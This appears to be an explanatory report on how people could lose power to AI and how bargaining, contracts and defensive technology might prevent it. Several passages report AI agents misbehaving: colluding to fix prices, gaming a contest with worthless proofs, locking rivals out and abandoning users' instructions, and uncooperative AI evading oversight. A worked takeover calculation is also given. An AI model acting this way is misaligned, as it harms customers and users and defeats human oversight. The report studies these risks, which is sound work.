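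Workers receive about 60% of American GDP, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of it. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that rely on oil revenue as examples of states that need their citizens less. These countries' governments don't depend much on taxing citizens, and can use the oil money to keep the elite and the army loyal.

People could lose influence while getting richer. If the economy grew tenfold while the share going to workers fell from 60% to 12%, workers would have twice as much money as before, but their spending would direct only a small part of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer afford necessities because AI-run businesses can outbid them for land and energy.

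Governments could tax AI and share out the proceeds, but here too, fixing one failure may cause the other. People would depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. Owning shares might not be enough to protect people either. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, which was rich and powerful when the Industrial Revolution began but still lost out to entrepreneurs.

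"Gradual Disempowerment", by Kulveit and colleagues, makes a strong case that people would lose bargaining power, but it is less clear that their institutions would then stop serving them. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil, so good institutions can survive a large source of income that doesn't come from taxing citizens. But Norway still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, while the paper describes a state that wouldn't need people for any of these roles.

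Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity*, criticises the paper for including only feedback that makes things worse, and for describing a society that slides toward catastrophe without serious opposition. In reality, people would form movements, strike, vote and fight over AI. They would also react to what they expect, just as a rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail. The largest disruptions might therefore come from fear of advanced AI, before it arrives.

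Resistance deserves more attention, especially in a slow takeoff, which gives it time to grow. Kulveit and colleagues do consider it, though. They expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence politics and public opinion, and countries that give up AI's benefits to fall behind those that don't. Resistance would have to succeed in most of the powerful countries at about the same time. It could also end in domination, if frightened voters gave one government sweeping powers over AI.

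Kulveit and colleagues quote Critch's 2024 estimate of an "additional 50% chance" that people will gradually cede control to AI and die out as a result, most likely losing control between 2030 and 2040. The arguments above show that making each AI system obey its owner would not be enough to rule out this outcome, but they don't support an estimate that precise.

### Raemon's few decades

Raemon thinks that even a fairly smooth takeoff would probably end ordinary human life within decades. This is despite assuming that the first superintelligences are somewhat kind, that defensive systems stop any AI that tries to seize power, and that Earth has special protection. Raemon also assumes that nobody fully solves the problem of giving AI the right goals and that no single authority can set rules for everyone. In that case, Raemon guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to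 80 years later, and considers 80 years very unrealistic.

Digital minds are easy to copy and modify, and at least a few lineages of them will try to expand as fast as they can. If these lineages start with 1% of all resources and double their holdings every year, while everyone else's holdings double every two years, they will own half of everything after about 13 years. This might do people little harm while the solar system still has unclaimed resources. Once those run out, AIs that take resources from others will outgrow AIs that don't, and people will be among the easiest to take from.

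One reply is that AIs would respect property rights. To trade with each other, they would need to agree on who owns what, and the existing rules are a convenient starting point. An AI that robbed people might also make other AIs worry about their own property. This is plausible, but settlers in North America had strong property rights among themselves and still took land from Native Americans.

Sparing people would also require very little sacrifice. Less than one part in two billion of the Sun's light reaches Earth, so a civilisation that captured the rest would lose almost nothing by leaving Earth alone. It would give up much more in the early years, when nearly all the mines, factories and power plants are still on Earth. And even when the sacrifice is small, somebody with power has to want to make it. For example, people could save many endangered species quite cheaply but often don't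 do so.

Competition may favour some human values. In the talk *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Millidge considers how these values might survive among many competing AIs. Ammann argues that honesty and respect help groups cooperate, so groups with these values may do better than groups without them. Human evolution shows that competition can produce real kindness. However, a commenter on the LessWrong copy of the talk objects that a sufficiently capable AI could work out when cooperation benefits it and cooperate without caring about anyone. AIs could also cooperate very well with each other and leave people out, particularly if people had little to offer.

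Raemon accepts that AIs with good values could agree on permanent safeguards, but thinks they would have to do it early. A year could be like centuries for minds that think hundreds of times faster than people, long enough for many generations of AI to drift from their original values. Safeguards strong enough to restrain every future AI would also require enormous power, and whoever controlled them could dominate everyone else.

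Raemon's argument gives good reasons to expect trouble if competition continues without limits, but its dates are little more than guesses. Someone who saw a steam engine in 1712 might have imagined trains, but not nuclear weapons or the internet.

### EleutherAI's model of two workforces

In 2026, the research group EleutherAI published a mathematical model of a narrower contest, between two kinds of AI labour that go into building AI. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct future systems, while uncooperative work makes this harder. Each kind tends to produce more of itself, because each generation of AI helps to build the next.

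The central version uses these values:

- Uncooperative work starts at 5% of AI labour. Developers observe misbehaviour in about 2.5% of cases, and the model assumes that they miss half of it.
- Cooperative AI accidentally produces uncooperative work at a rate of 0.062, which EleutherAI calls leakage.
- Both kinds of work reproduce equally well before leakage and correction.
- Developers have so far fixed about 28% of all misbehaviour, which is a little over half of what they observe.
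- Uncooperative AI is twice as effective at evading monitoring as cooperative AI is at improving it.

Let *q* be the uncooperative share and *f* the fraction of misbehaviour that developers have fixed. Once human labour is small by comparison, 100 units of AI labour produce

100 · (1 − *f*) · [*q* + 0.062 · (1 − *q*)]

units of new uncooperative work. In the central version, *q* eventually settles at about 25%. By then, evasion has pushed *f* down to roughly 19%. The 25 uncooperative units reproduce themselves and the other 75 leak 4.7 more, for a total of 29.7. Developers catch and fix 5.6 of these, which leaves about 24. They turn some of the 5.6 into cooperative work and throw away the other four or so, so total new production is 96 units. Since 24 is a quarter of 96, the share stays where it is.

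EleutherAI treats anything above 10% as high risk, though it acknowledges that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary. The central path crosses it about 1.4 years after AI starts contributing as much to AI development as people do. When EleutherAI ran the model many times with different values, only 35% of the runs ended below 10%. Halving the leakage, tripling the monitoring, or fixing known problems six times as fast would each keep the central path under the threshold. Fixing alone can't get the share much below 8% at any speed, because developers can only fix problems they have noticed.

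The model assumes that all misbehaviour can reproduce itself, which EleutherAI says isn't true today but expects to become more true. If only a tenth of misbehaviour could, the uncooperative share would settle at about 1.5% instead of 25%. Nobody has measured this fraction well, though it alone can change the result from dangerous to fairly safe. The model also assumes that companies and governments never respond to bad news by spending more on safety, and that leakage stays constant as AI gets more capable.

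We can't use the model to judge whether a slow takeoff is safer, because it measures time by the growth of AI labour. If everything happens twice as fast, the uncooperative share goes through the same values in half the time. This assumes that monitoring speeds up along with everything else. If some monitoring depends on people who work at a fixed pace, halving the speed of takeoff would let them do twice as much between doublings of AI labour, and a slower takeoff would be safer.

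The model starts when AI makes AI development only 20% faster. The AI Futures Project's November estimate for Anthropic was 70%. If that estimate is right, the company is already most of the way to the point where AI and people contribute equally.

### What would count for or against erosion

Economic growth and rising incomes are poor evidence of whether people are losing control, since Christiano, Critch, and Kulveit and colleagues all expect people to prosper for a while. A falling share of income for workers is more relevant, but it could also happen while people remain firmly in charge. What happens to people and institutions that try to keep control is more informative.

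| Situation | Evidence for erosion | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Some firms keep people in charge of major decisions | They lose business to firms that don't | They keep up with their rivals |
| A government gets more of its revenue from AI and less from wages | Citizens lose services or rights | Voters still get the policies they ask for |
| An organisation tries to take a task back from AI | It can't, or the cost keeps rising | It succeeds at a bearable cost |
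| A country regulates AI strictly | It falls behind and relaxes its rules | It prospers, or others copy it |

Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes, how much money it spends without supervision, and how complicated laws become. Most businesses have little to measure so far, since hardly any say AI has changed how many people they employ. AI companies are a better place to look, because AI already leads a substantial share of the research at Anthropic.

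In EleutherAI's model, a useful indicator is how much misbehaviour developers observe when AI and people contribute equally to AI development. If the rate is no higher than today's, the chance of staying below the 10% threshold rises from 35% to 60%. If it is higher, the chance falls to 29%. But a low rate cannot prove that things are going well, because every good path in the simulations has a bad one that looks almost identical from outside.

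Developers can partly get around this by testing old models again with new methods. Anthropic's recent reports show that newer audits tend to find more misbehaviour in the same model, so the earlier audits probably missed some. If new audits eventually stop finding more in old models, developers can estimate how much they originally missed. To make the comparison, they would need to preserve the old models and records of how people used them.

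## Bargaining between people and AI systems

To avoid both domination and erosion, Ammann proposed in 2026 that people and AI systems form coalitions whose members can quickly and easily find, negotiate and enforce deals. These deals would be Pareto improvements, meaning they leave at least one member better off and nobody worse off. The coalition would use part of its gains to defend against rogue AI and part to make membership attractive. She hopes each success will make the next one easier, because a richer and safer coalition attracts more members and is harder to attack.

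Ammann's proposal depends on progress staying gradual and no actor dominating the rest for some years, as she expects. Ammann, a technical specialist at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) according to the Future of Life Institute Podcast, accepts that a fast takeoff is possible and that her plan may not help much if one comes soon. She expected coding agents to speed up AI research measurably by the end of 2026, which fits METR's finding at Anthropic. But if the AI Futures Project's November forecasts are right, people may have only about a year to build what she proposes.

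The Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, a chapter of a book about voluntary cooperation, makes an earlier case against relying on a single controlling AI, even a well-intentioned one. Markets and constitutions already let people with conflicting goals cooperate without first agreeing on what everyone should want, so the chapter proposes extending them to AI. It also warns that a country that expected a rival's AI to take over the world would have a reason to attack first, even if the expectation was wrong. Spreading power among many AI systems would reduce that danger, provided none of them can simply use force.

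### The noisy data centre

The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1960 that people could settle many conflicts over pollution or noise through private deals if transaction costs were low enough. These are the costs of finding, negotiating, checking and enforcing an agreement, and they usually prevent such deals. Krier argues in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* that AI could cut these costs enough for millions of people to bargain over matters that governments now settle with blunt rules. Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

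In his plan, everyone has an AI delegate that knows their preferences and negotiates for them. If a child with asthma lives on your street, your delegate asks a high price for letting diesel trucks through. A delivery company's delegate then pays you and your neighbours or picks another route. ARIA has a research programme on similar ideas. In its thesis, Obadia (2026) imagines many agents that can "cheaply mobilise, negotiate, and verify on our behalf".

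Suppose a data centre gains 100 from running at night, and the noise costs each of its 200 neighbours 0.3, or 60 in total. If the neighbours have a right to quiet, the data centre could pay them to accept the noise. But negotiating with 200 people by hand costs 60, which is more than the net gain of 40, so no deal is worth making. If AI delegates cut the negotiating cost to 5, any payment between 0.3 and 0.475 per neighbour leaves nobody worse off. The table uses a payment of 0.4 and compares each outcome with a night when the data centre doesn't run.

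| Who starts with the right | Cost of negotiating | What happens | Data centre | All neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours, to quiet | 60 | No deal, so no night running | 0 | 0 |
| Neighbours, to quiet | 5 | Data centre pays 80 and runs | +15 | +20 |
| Data centre, to make noise | 60 or 5 | Data centre runs and pays nothing | +100 | −60 |

In the bottom row, AI delegates make no difference because the neighbours would pay at most 60 for silence and the data centre would need at least 100. Cheap bargaining would help the neighbours if night running were worth only 40 to the data centre. They could then pay it 50 to stay off. With the 5 they pay for the negotiation, they would spend 55, which is less than the 60 that the noise costs them.

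"Nobody worse off" therefore means very little until someone has decided what people start with. Krier calls that decision a constitutional choice. He would begin with the rights that courts have built up over centuries and let democracies change them.

*Applications of the Coase Theorem* (2020) lists the assumptions behind the formal version of Coase's argument: people know each other's preferences, act rationally, face no transaction costs, and don't value a right more just because they already have it. Real people often do value a right more once they have it. If the neighbours would each pay only 0.3 for quiet but want 0.6 to give it up, the data centre has to offer 120 in total for something worth 100, so there is no deal even if negotiating costs nothing. Who holds the right at the start then determines what happens at night as well as who gets richer. An AI delegate could talk its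 owner out of the higher price, but Krier leaves open whether it should.

### Getting 200 people to agree

Even when negotiation is easy, every neighbour wants to sign last, because the last one can hold out for more. If 199 neighbours have already accepted 0.3 each, the last can demand up to 35.3, more than a hundred times what the noise costs them, and the data centre will still gain from paying.

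Krier suggests that the neighbours form a club. Each privately enters the lowest payment they would accept, and software turns the answers into a single take-it-or-leave-it offer with the same payment for everyone. He thinks each neighbour would do best to answer honestly, because an exaggerated figure could prevent the deal without raising their own payment.

Whether neighbours gain by exaggerating depends on how the software sets the payment. If it uses the highest figure anyone enters, a neighbour who enters 0.47 instead of 0.3 raises everyone's payment, including their own. If it fixes the payment at 0.4 in advance, nobody gains by exaggerating, but a single neighbour who really needs 0.5 can block the deal. If each of the 200 neighbours independently has a 1% chance of needing more than 0.4, they will all accept only about 13% of the time. Letting a majority overrule the rest would save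 most of the blocked deals, but it would leave some people worse off, which Ammann's coalitions are meant to avoid.

Krier proposes two further remedies. People who name a very high price would regularly pay a percentage of it as a tax, and groups that veto a project would compensate everyone the veto harms. These could work, but somebody would have to impose them on people who would rather not pay.

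The opposite problem arises when many people have to pay for something they all want. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) considers firms that replace workers with AI and so reduce demand for every other firm's products. The harm one firm does to any other is too small to be worth negotiating over, but the total is large. Coase accepted, as the paper notes, that private bargaining breaks down when many parties are involved. AI delegates could make thousands of tiny negotiations practical, but each firm would still do best by letting the others pay for restraint.

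### Four costs and what might lower them

Ammann divides transaction costs into four kinds and proposes infrastructure for each.

| Cost | In the data centre example | What she proposes building |
|---|---|---|
| Information | How loud is it in each house? | Shared models of the world, sensor networks, prediction markets, ways to compute with private data without revealing it |
| Deliberation | How much does each neighbour mind? | Tools that help people and groups work out what they want |
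| Bargaining | How do they split the gain of 40? | Negotiation rules that reward honesty, AI delegates with limits that others can check |
| Enforcement | Does the data centre keep to the agreed noise level? | Tamper-evident sensors, secure hardware, software that can prove what it has done |

She also wants better tools for checking AI's work, since a well-meaning delegate can still misunderstand its instructions or be sabotaged. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a 2025 chapter by the economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, also predicts that AI agents will dramatically reduce transaction costs, and that people will weigh the effort they save against the quality of the agents' decisions. Researchers have begun to measure that quality.

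Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which four agents had to choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, while the facts that only one agent knew favoured the right one. Over 400 trials per model, groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running other models only 17–36%. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Negotiators often have reasons to hide information from each other, which these agents did not.

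*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) simulated a market in which some AI agents shopped on behalf of customers and others sold on behalf of businesses. The best models came close to the ideal result only when search worked perfectly, and did much worse as the market grew. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, so replying quickly was worth 10 to 30 times as much to a seller as offering better quality.

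Some friction is also useful. A commenter on Krier's essay pointed out that AI lets people send out endless tailored job applications, so an application no longer shows that the applicant really wants the job. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents sharing a computer system submitted 2.4 million job requests, and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an experiment in December 2025 in which 69 employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them for a week. Claude interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to trade, then negotiated on its own with a budget of $100 per person. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees exchanged the goods. They rated the deals at about 4 on a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, and 46% said they would pay for such a service. One agent bought an employee a snowboard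 identical to one he already had, which shows that a short interview can reveal a person's tastes but miss what they already own.

The volunteers were colleagues trading cheap items in a friendly market, so this is weak evidence about contested deals, but much better evidence that negotiation can take almost no human effort.

Easier bargaining can also help people cheat. Anthropic had three to eight agents compete as sellers in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. Without one, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. Each seller gained at the customers' expense. An agreement can therefore harm everyone outside a coalition even if it leaves no member worse off, so who gets to join matters as much as how well the members bargain.

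### Making promises binding

A company can copy, replace or delete an AI agent at any time, so the agent may have no lasting reputation to protect by keeping its promises. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether contracts could take the place of reputation.

Two copies of the same model played on a four-by-four board of red and blue squares. Players had to give up a chip of a square's colour to step on it, and each started with chips of only one colour, plus two green ones for the start and finish. They could promise to provide chips for each other's moves and later break the promise. Reaching the finish earned 20 points, plus 5 for each chip left over.

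Without contracts, the players broke 32% of these promises on average. The rate ranged from 1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 94% for the smaller of two Qwen models. When the players could first negotiate a contract that software enforced automatically, their combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where neither player could finish alone, both reached the goal 61% of the time without a contract and 79% with an automatic one. With a contract in ordinary language that another AI interpreted, the figure fell to 46%, because the players relied too heavily on the contract and made too few of the extra trades they still needed. The six models were fairly old or small, and five of them played each board only once under each type of contract, so the direction of the results matters more than the exact percentages.

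*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) compares contracts with other ways of getting selfish agents to cooperate. One of its four games is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. A contract can reverse this, for example by making a lone defector pay the other player 2. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 1 instead of 3, and cooperating with a defector earns 2 instead of nothing, so each player does better by cooperating whatever the other does.

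All six models defected throughout when they played the games once without any mechanism to encourage cooperation. Contracts and mediators worked best. A mediator is a trusted third party that chooses a move for every player who delegates the decision to it. Playing repeatedly with the same partner also produced cooperation, but much of it disappeared when partners kept changing.

Tewolde and colleagues then simulated competition in which the more successful models became more common. Under these mechanisms, competition made cooperation more frequent. This is some of the best evidence for Ammann's hope that cooperation can win in a competitive world. But the players couldn't break the contracts or overpower the mediator, and in the real world someone has to provide enforcement that the strongest player can't escape.

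It also has to be quick. Frontier's *AI Is Starting to Build Its Successor. Who Gets to Say Wait?* (2026) describes how Google DeepMind researchers put a hundred AI agents in a simulated mathematics conference. One agent found a way to get credit for worthless proofs, and others copied it. Some agents reported the cheating, but the contest collapsed in about half an hour, before any person had read the complaints.

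### Why a stronger AI would join

A selfish AI would compare what it gets from cooperating with what it might get by taking over. Let *c* be the value of cooperating, *T* the value of a successful takeover, *p* its chance of success and *k* the cost of trying. If a failed attempt earns nothing, the AI does better by attacking when

*pT* − *k* > *c*.

With *T* = 100, *k* = 10 and *c* = 40, the AI attacks if its chance of success, *p*, is above 50%. Ammann's four reasons for expecting strong AI systems to cooperate mostly work by changing these numbers. A decisive strategic advantage means *p* is close to 1, so in this example the AI attacks unless cooperation is worth more than 90.

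**Gains from trade** raise *c*. The Foresight Institute chapter points out that trade can help both sides even if one of them is better at everything. Suppose an AI can design 1,000 parts or write 1,000 reports in an hour, while a person can design one part or write two reports. Each report costs the AI one part it could have designed, but costs the person only half a part, so both gain if the person writes reports and sells them to the AI for between half a part and one part each. But the AI could write those two reports itself in about seven seconds, so the gain is tiny. The argument is stronger for an AI trading with a whole economy that owns most of the mines, factories and power plants, though an AI with a decisive advantage could take those without paying.

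**Raising the cost of attack** lowers *p* and raises *k*. How far a coalition can raise it depends on whether defence can beat attack. By definition, it cannot protect against an actor with a decisive advantage, and Ammann says such an actor is the main thing that would defeat her plan.

**Abundance** brings *c* closer to *T*. If most of the energy and matter within reach belongs to nobody, an AI gains very little by fighting people for their small share. This reason to cooperate can apply even when the AI has a decisive advantage. In the example, an AI with *p* = 1 would still cooperate if *c* were 95. The reason is weakest early on, while most usable resources are still on Earth.

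Like people, an AI that tries to become more powerful by building a better one can't be sure the new system will keep its goals. It may prefer to improve its tools and cooperate with others, which would slow the race and give a coalition more time. But an AI already strong enough could take over first and build its successor afterwards. Less careful AI systems would also tend to get ahead in a competitive world.

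These reasons matter somewhat while several actors remain comparably strong, but agreements made then have to last beyond that period. Krier raises a related problem that the economist Daron Acemoglu described for governments. People with political power can't credibly promise not to abuse it later, because nobody can enforce a contract against them. Krier hopes that public records and automated audits would give people in power more to lose by abusing it. That may restrain a government that needs its citizens, but it is less likely to restrain an AI that doesn't need people.

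The problem still arises in a slow takeoff, but gradually. Suppose the AI's chance of winning a fight rises from 20% to 90% over three years. At first, it does better by keeping an agreement worth 40 to it than by fighting. By the end, the other members would have to offer it more than 80. Each new deal could leave nobody worse off than a fight would, and the AI would still end up with nearly everything. An AI that could seize a town's water supply could even charge the town for a promise not to seize it.

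Anthropic's report includes a small test of conflict between agents of equal strength. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without being told about the others. Each model had 120 runs. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, while most runs with two older models ended by force or didn't end within the four-hour limit. Some Mythos agents locked the others out before making peace, so greater ability didn't simply make them gentler. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents held a contest between their versions, and the losers gave up what their users had asked for.

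The results are encouraging, but only about peace between equals, because none of the agents had a lasting advantage over the rest. A delegate that settles a conflict by dropping its owner's instructions may also be a poor representative.

People would therefore be safe from an AI with a decisive advantage only if it cared about them or if abundance made attacking them pointless. Ammann accepts that alignment is part of the answer, and thinks existing methods can produce essentially aligned AI systems. If so, bargaining can help people and those systems defend themselves against the exceptions. But if existing methods fall short, the strongest members of her coalition could be the greatest threat to it.

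### People with little to trade

Ammann acknowledges that Coase's argument doesn't make outcomes fair and that the rich usually gain more from trade. She thinks this may be tolerable if everyone's wealth grows fast enough. If Alice starts with 2 and Bob with 1, and both double every year, Bob always has what Alice had a year earlier. But someone who starts with nothing never catches up, and Bob stays only one year behind only if his holdings grow as fast as Alice's. If hers double every year and his every two years, he is six years behind after ten years.

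Differences in wealth also distort bargaining. If poorer neighbours would accept 0.1 each for the noise because they need the cash, the data centre saves 40 by moving next to them, even if the noise bothers them just as much. Krier makes the same point about a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply. He would leave some decisions, such as those about the character of a neighbourhood, to votes in which everyone counts equally. He also thinks delegates would help poor people organise, since 10,000 residents could use them to agree on a joint price for a factory's pollution almost instantly.

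Differences in the quality of people's AI delegates could create another inequality. In Project Deal, Anthropic secretly ran extra versions of the market in which some employees had Claude Opus 4.5 and others the weaker Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, when the median price was $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle for $38. Yet people with Haiku rated their deals about as fair (4.06) as people with Opus did (4.05). Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people with Haiku couldn't have closed the gap that way.

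Krier proposes that governments give everyone either a basic delegate, much as they provide public defenders, or an allowance of compute to spend as they like. A basic delegate would give everyone some representation, but the Project Deal result suggests that it could still lose steadily to a better one without its owner noticing.

The board game results are more hopeful. On half of the boards, one player could finish alone and the other needed help. Automatic contracts raised the weaker player's score by 68% and made no significant difference to the stronger player's. Wyse and colleagues suggest that the stronger players may not have seen how to use their advantage. If so, more capable models might demand better terms. When the contracts divided points instead of moves, 39% of the contracts on the unequal boards gave points to only one side.

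Some dangers can't be left to bargaining. Krier says that nobody should make a deal with a person planning to release a deadly pathogen, and that the state has to forbid such acts, enforce contracts and protect basic rights. His delegates would work within those laws. Poor people's protection would therefore depend heavily on the state still serving them, which Kulveit and colleagues doubt it would do once it no longer needs their work or taxes.

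People are in a stronger position to bargain before that happens, while AI companies still need their labour, land, electricity and permission to build. A fixed nightly payment to the 200 neighbours would buy a shrinking share of a fast-growing economy. If they take part of their payment as shares in the data centre, their income can grow with it, as long as somebody enforces their ownership.

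## Making society harder to damage

Some people and AI systems will refuse to bargain, and others will break their agreements. Society can limit the damage they do by restricting what AI can do and by preparing for what AI will do anyway. This preparation builds AI resilience, which is society's capacity to withstand, absorb and recover from harm that AI causes or enables.

### Restricting AI and adapting to it

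*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes capability modification from adaptation. A company that trains its model to refuse to write fraudulent emails is modifying a capability. A bank that phones customers before it sends a large transfer is adapting, and its check works whoever built the AI. Climate policy has the same division, between cutting emissions and building flood defences.

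The paper traces harm from AI through five steps, and people can intervene at each one. Its main example is spear phishing, in which a criminal sends someone a deceptive email written specifically for them.

| Step | What happens | What people can do |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains an AI that can write convincing personal emails | Train it to refuse such requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to it | Offer it only through a monitored service and ban abusers |
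| Use | A criminal targets the staff of an arms manufacturer | **Avoid:** make staff contact details hard to find, and make punishment likely |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for an email and the criminal gets into the files | **Defend:** flag suspicious emails, and let only a few people open sensitive files, with a colleague's approval |
| Impact | The criminal sells the files to a foreign state, which copies a weapon | **Remedy:** plant false documents among the real ones, and discourage engineers with the necessary know-how from working for that state |

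The last three rows are forms of adaptation. None of these measures has to be nearly perfect. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halve the expected damage, only an eighth remains. But this assumes that they fail independently, which may not be true, because an AI good enough to fool the staff may also be good at spotting the false documents.

Bernardi and colleagues apply the same steps to election manipulation, attacks on infrastructure, and people gradually handing important decisions to AI. For the last problem, they suggest limits on automation, audits, and ways to remove harmful AI systems from their roles. Adaptation is probably weakest here because, unlike installing a spam filter, keeping people in charge of every major decision might put a company at a disadvantage to its competitors.

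### Why restrictions wear out

Restrictions work best while only a few companies can build a dangerous system. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic offered to train a model with the same performance for a tenth of that. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that costs $100 million today would cost $100,000 in six years. Governments would then have to supervise thousands of small developers, and eventually individuals, in every country.

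Safeguards also fail on models that already exist. Some developers leave them out, and users can often remove them cheaply from models they have downloaded. Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers. Restrictions can also block good uses. For example, removing a model's virology knowledge would prevent it from helping terrorists make viruses, but also from helping scientists fight them.

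When a company withholds a dangerous model, everyone else gains time to prepare, though perhaps not much. *Exploited Flaws Typically Take Three Months to Patch, Moody’s Finds* (Poireault, 2026) reports an estimate by the UK AI Security Institute that downloadable models are four to seven months behind the best models in hacking ability, down from six to ten months. The delay is therefore roughly half a year, and it helps little if people don't use it to prepare.

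Societies have adapted to dangerous technology before. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of cars. Road deaths rose with the number of vehicles, then began to fall around 1970 even though the number of vehicles kept growing. Seat belts, airbags, speed limits and drink-driving laws all helped, but the decline began only after cars had been common for decades.

### Steering technology toward defence

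Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wants to speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) calls this defensive acceleration and adds that the technologies should not give a central authority more power. He thinks these aims support each other. Good defences would reduce the risk of domination, because where attack is easy, people either live with a constant risk of catastrophe or accept a protector who may then rule them permanently.

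Software looks like a good place to start because a program has a finite number of flaws, and its developers can search for them before anyone else does and send the same fix to every user. But an attacker needs only one flaw. Suppose a program has 100 serious flaws, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding each one that remains.

| Flaws fixed | Chance that the attacker finds at least one |
|---|---|
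| 0 | almost 100% |
| 50 | 99.5% |
| 90 | 65% |
| 99 | 10% |
| 100 | 0% |

If a piece of software has a hundred flaws, fixing the first fifty achieves almost nothing, and most of the benefit comes from fixing the last ten. AI that finds nearly every flaw could therefore favour defence in the long run, even if AI that finds half of them mostly helps attackers. But programmers keep adding new code that has new flaws.

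Other threats are harder to defend against. Nobody can update the human immune system overnight, and no city has a cheap defence against a nuclear explosion. Protection from these threats has to come mostly from preventing attacks.

The objection Buterin found most compelling was that superintelligence may be only a few years away. In that case, critics said, speeding up good technology isn't enough, and governments also have to slow down harmful technology. He responded by supporting legal liability for harm done with AI and, if that proved insufficient, the ability to temporarily cut the world's computing power.

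Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, agrees that many defences look unrealistic on a short timeline. But he points out that the *AI 2027* scenario has AI curing cancer and even ageing by 2029, so defenders would have extraordinary technology too. A commenter on *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the LessWrong discussion of his essay, replied that the defences would come from the same AI systems that were planning the takeover, and those systems could make them badly. More AI companies might not help if they all trained their models on similar data with similar methods.

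The commenter is right about the scenario in which the best AI systems work together against people. Buterin's argument is stronger if several independent AI systems exist, or if people can check a defence without trusting its designer.

### Project Glasswing

The largest test of defensive acceleration so far began on 7 April 2026. Anthropic judged its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, too good at hacking to release publicly. Instead, it gave the model to selected organisations through Project Glasswing so that they could find and repair their own security flaws before attackers had a similar model.

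By late May, about 50 partners had found more than ten thousand high- or critical-severity flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of the internet's traffic, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model. In wolfSSL, a security library that billions of devices use, Mythos found a way to forge certificates that would have let an attacker perfectly imitate a bank's website.

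It is less clear how much of this was due to a better model. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen benchmarks and put Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a range of 3 to 13 months. But those benchmarks mostly measure how well AI can exploit a flaw that is already known. The number of serious flaws recorded at 21 large organisations also jumped, to 262% above the 2025 level in May. Spending on the search jumped at the same time, though, so older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same effort behind them.

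Epoch AI thinks the practical gain in finding flaws came mostly from fewer false alarms. A model that can build a working attack can use it to confirm that a flaw is real. This complicates defensive acceleration, because the ability to build attacks makes a model dangerous as well as better at defense.

Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. Anthropic also searched open-source software, which anyone may use and which volunteers often maintain. The public dashboard of Anthropic (2026) gives these totals for 2 November:

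| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that AI found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

More than half of the reports went straight to maintainers without outside review, so some are probably mistaken. Even so, maintainers had patched only about one in eight. In early September the same dashboard showed 421 patches. Over the next two months, AI found 57 new possible flaws for every new patch.

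VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (Patrick Garrity, 2026) is harsher. Garrity counted only 217 fixes in Anthropic's detailed ledger, which doesn't match the dashboard. He traced 442 officially catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic, about 0.5% of the year's total, and attackers had exploited just two of them. That could mean the flaws matter little or that the project is working, since its purpose is to fix flaws before attackers use them. But many of the flaws seem less serious than Anthropic suggested. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Garrity (2026) found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while the maintainers rated only 51.3% that way.

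The public figures leave out much of the benefit. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that they don't include the repairs that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly make to their own products. Companies also work faster on code they own. Customers of a separate Anthropic security tool used it to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

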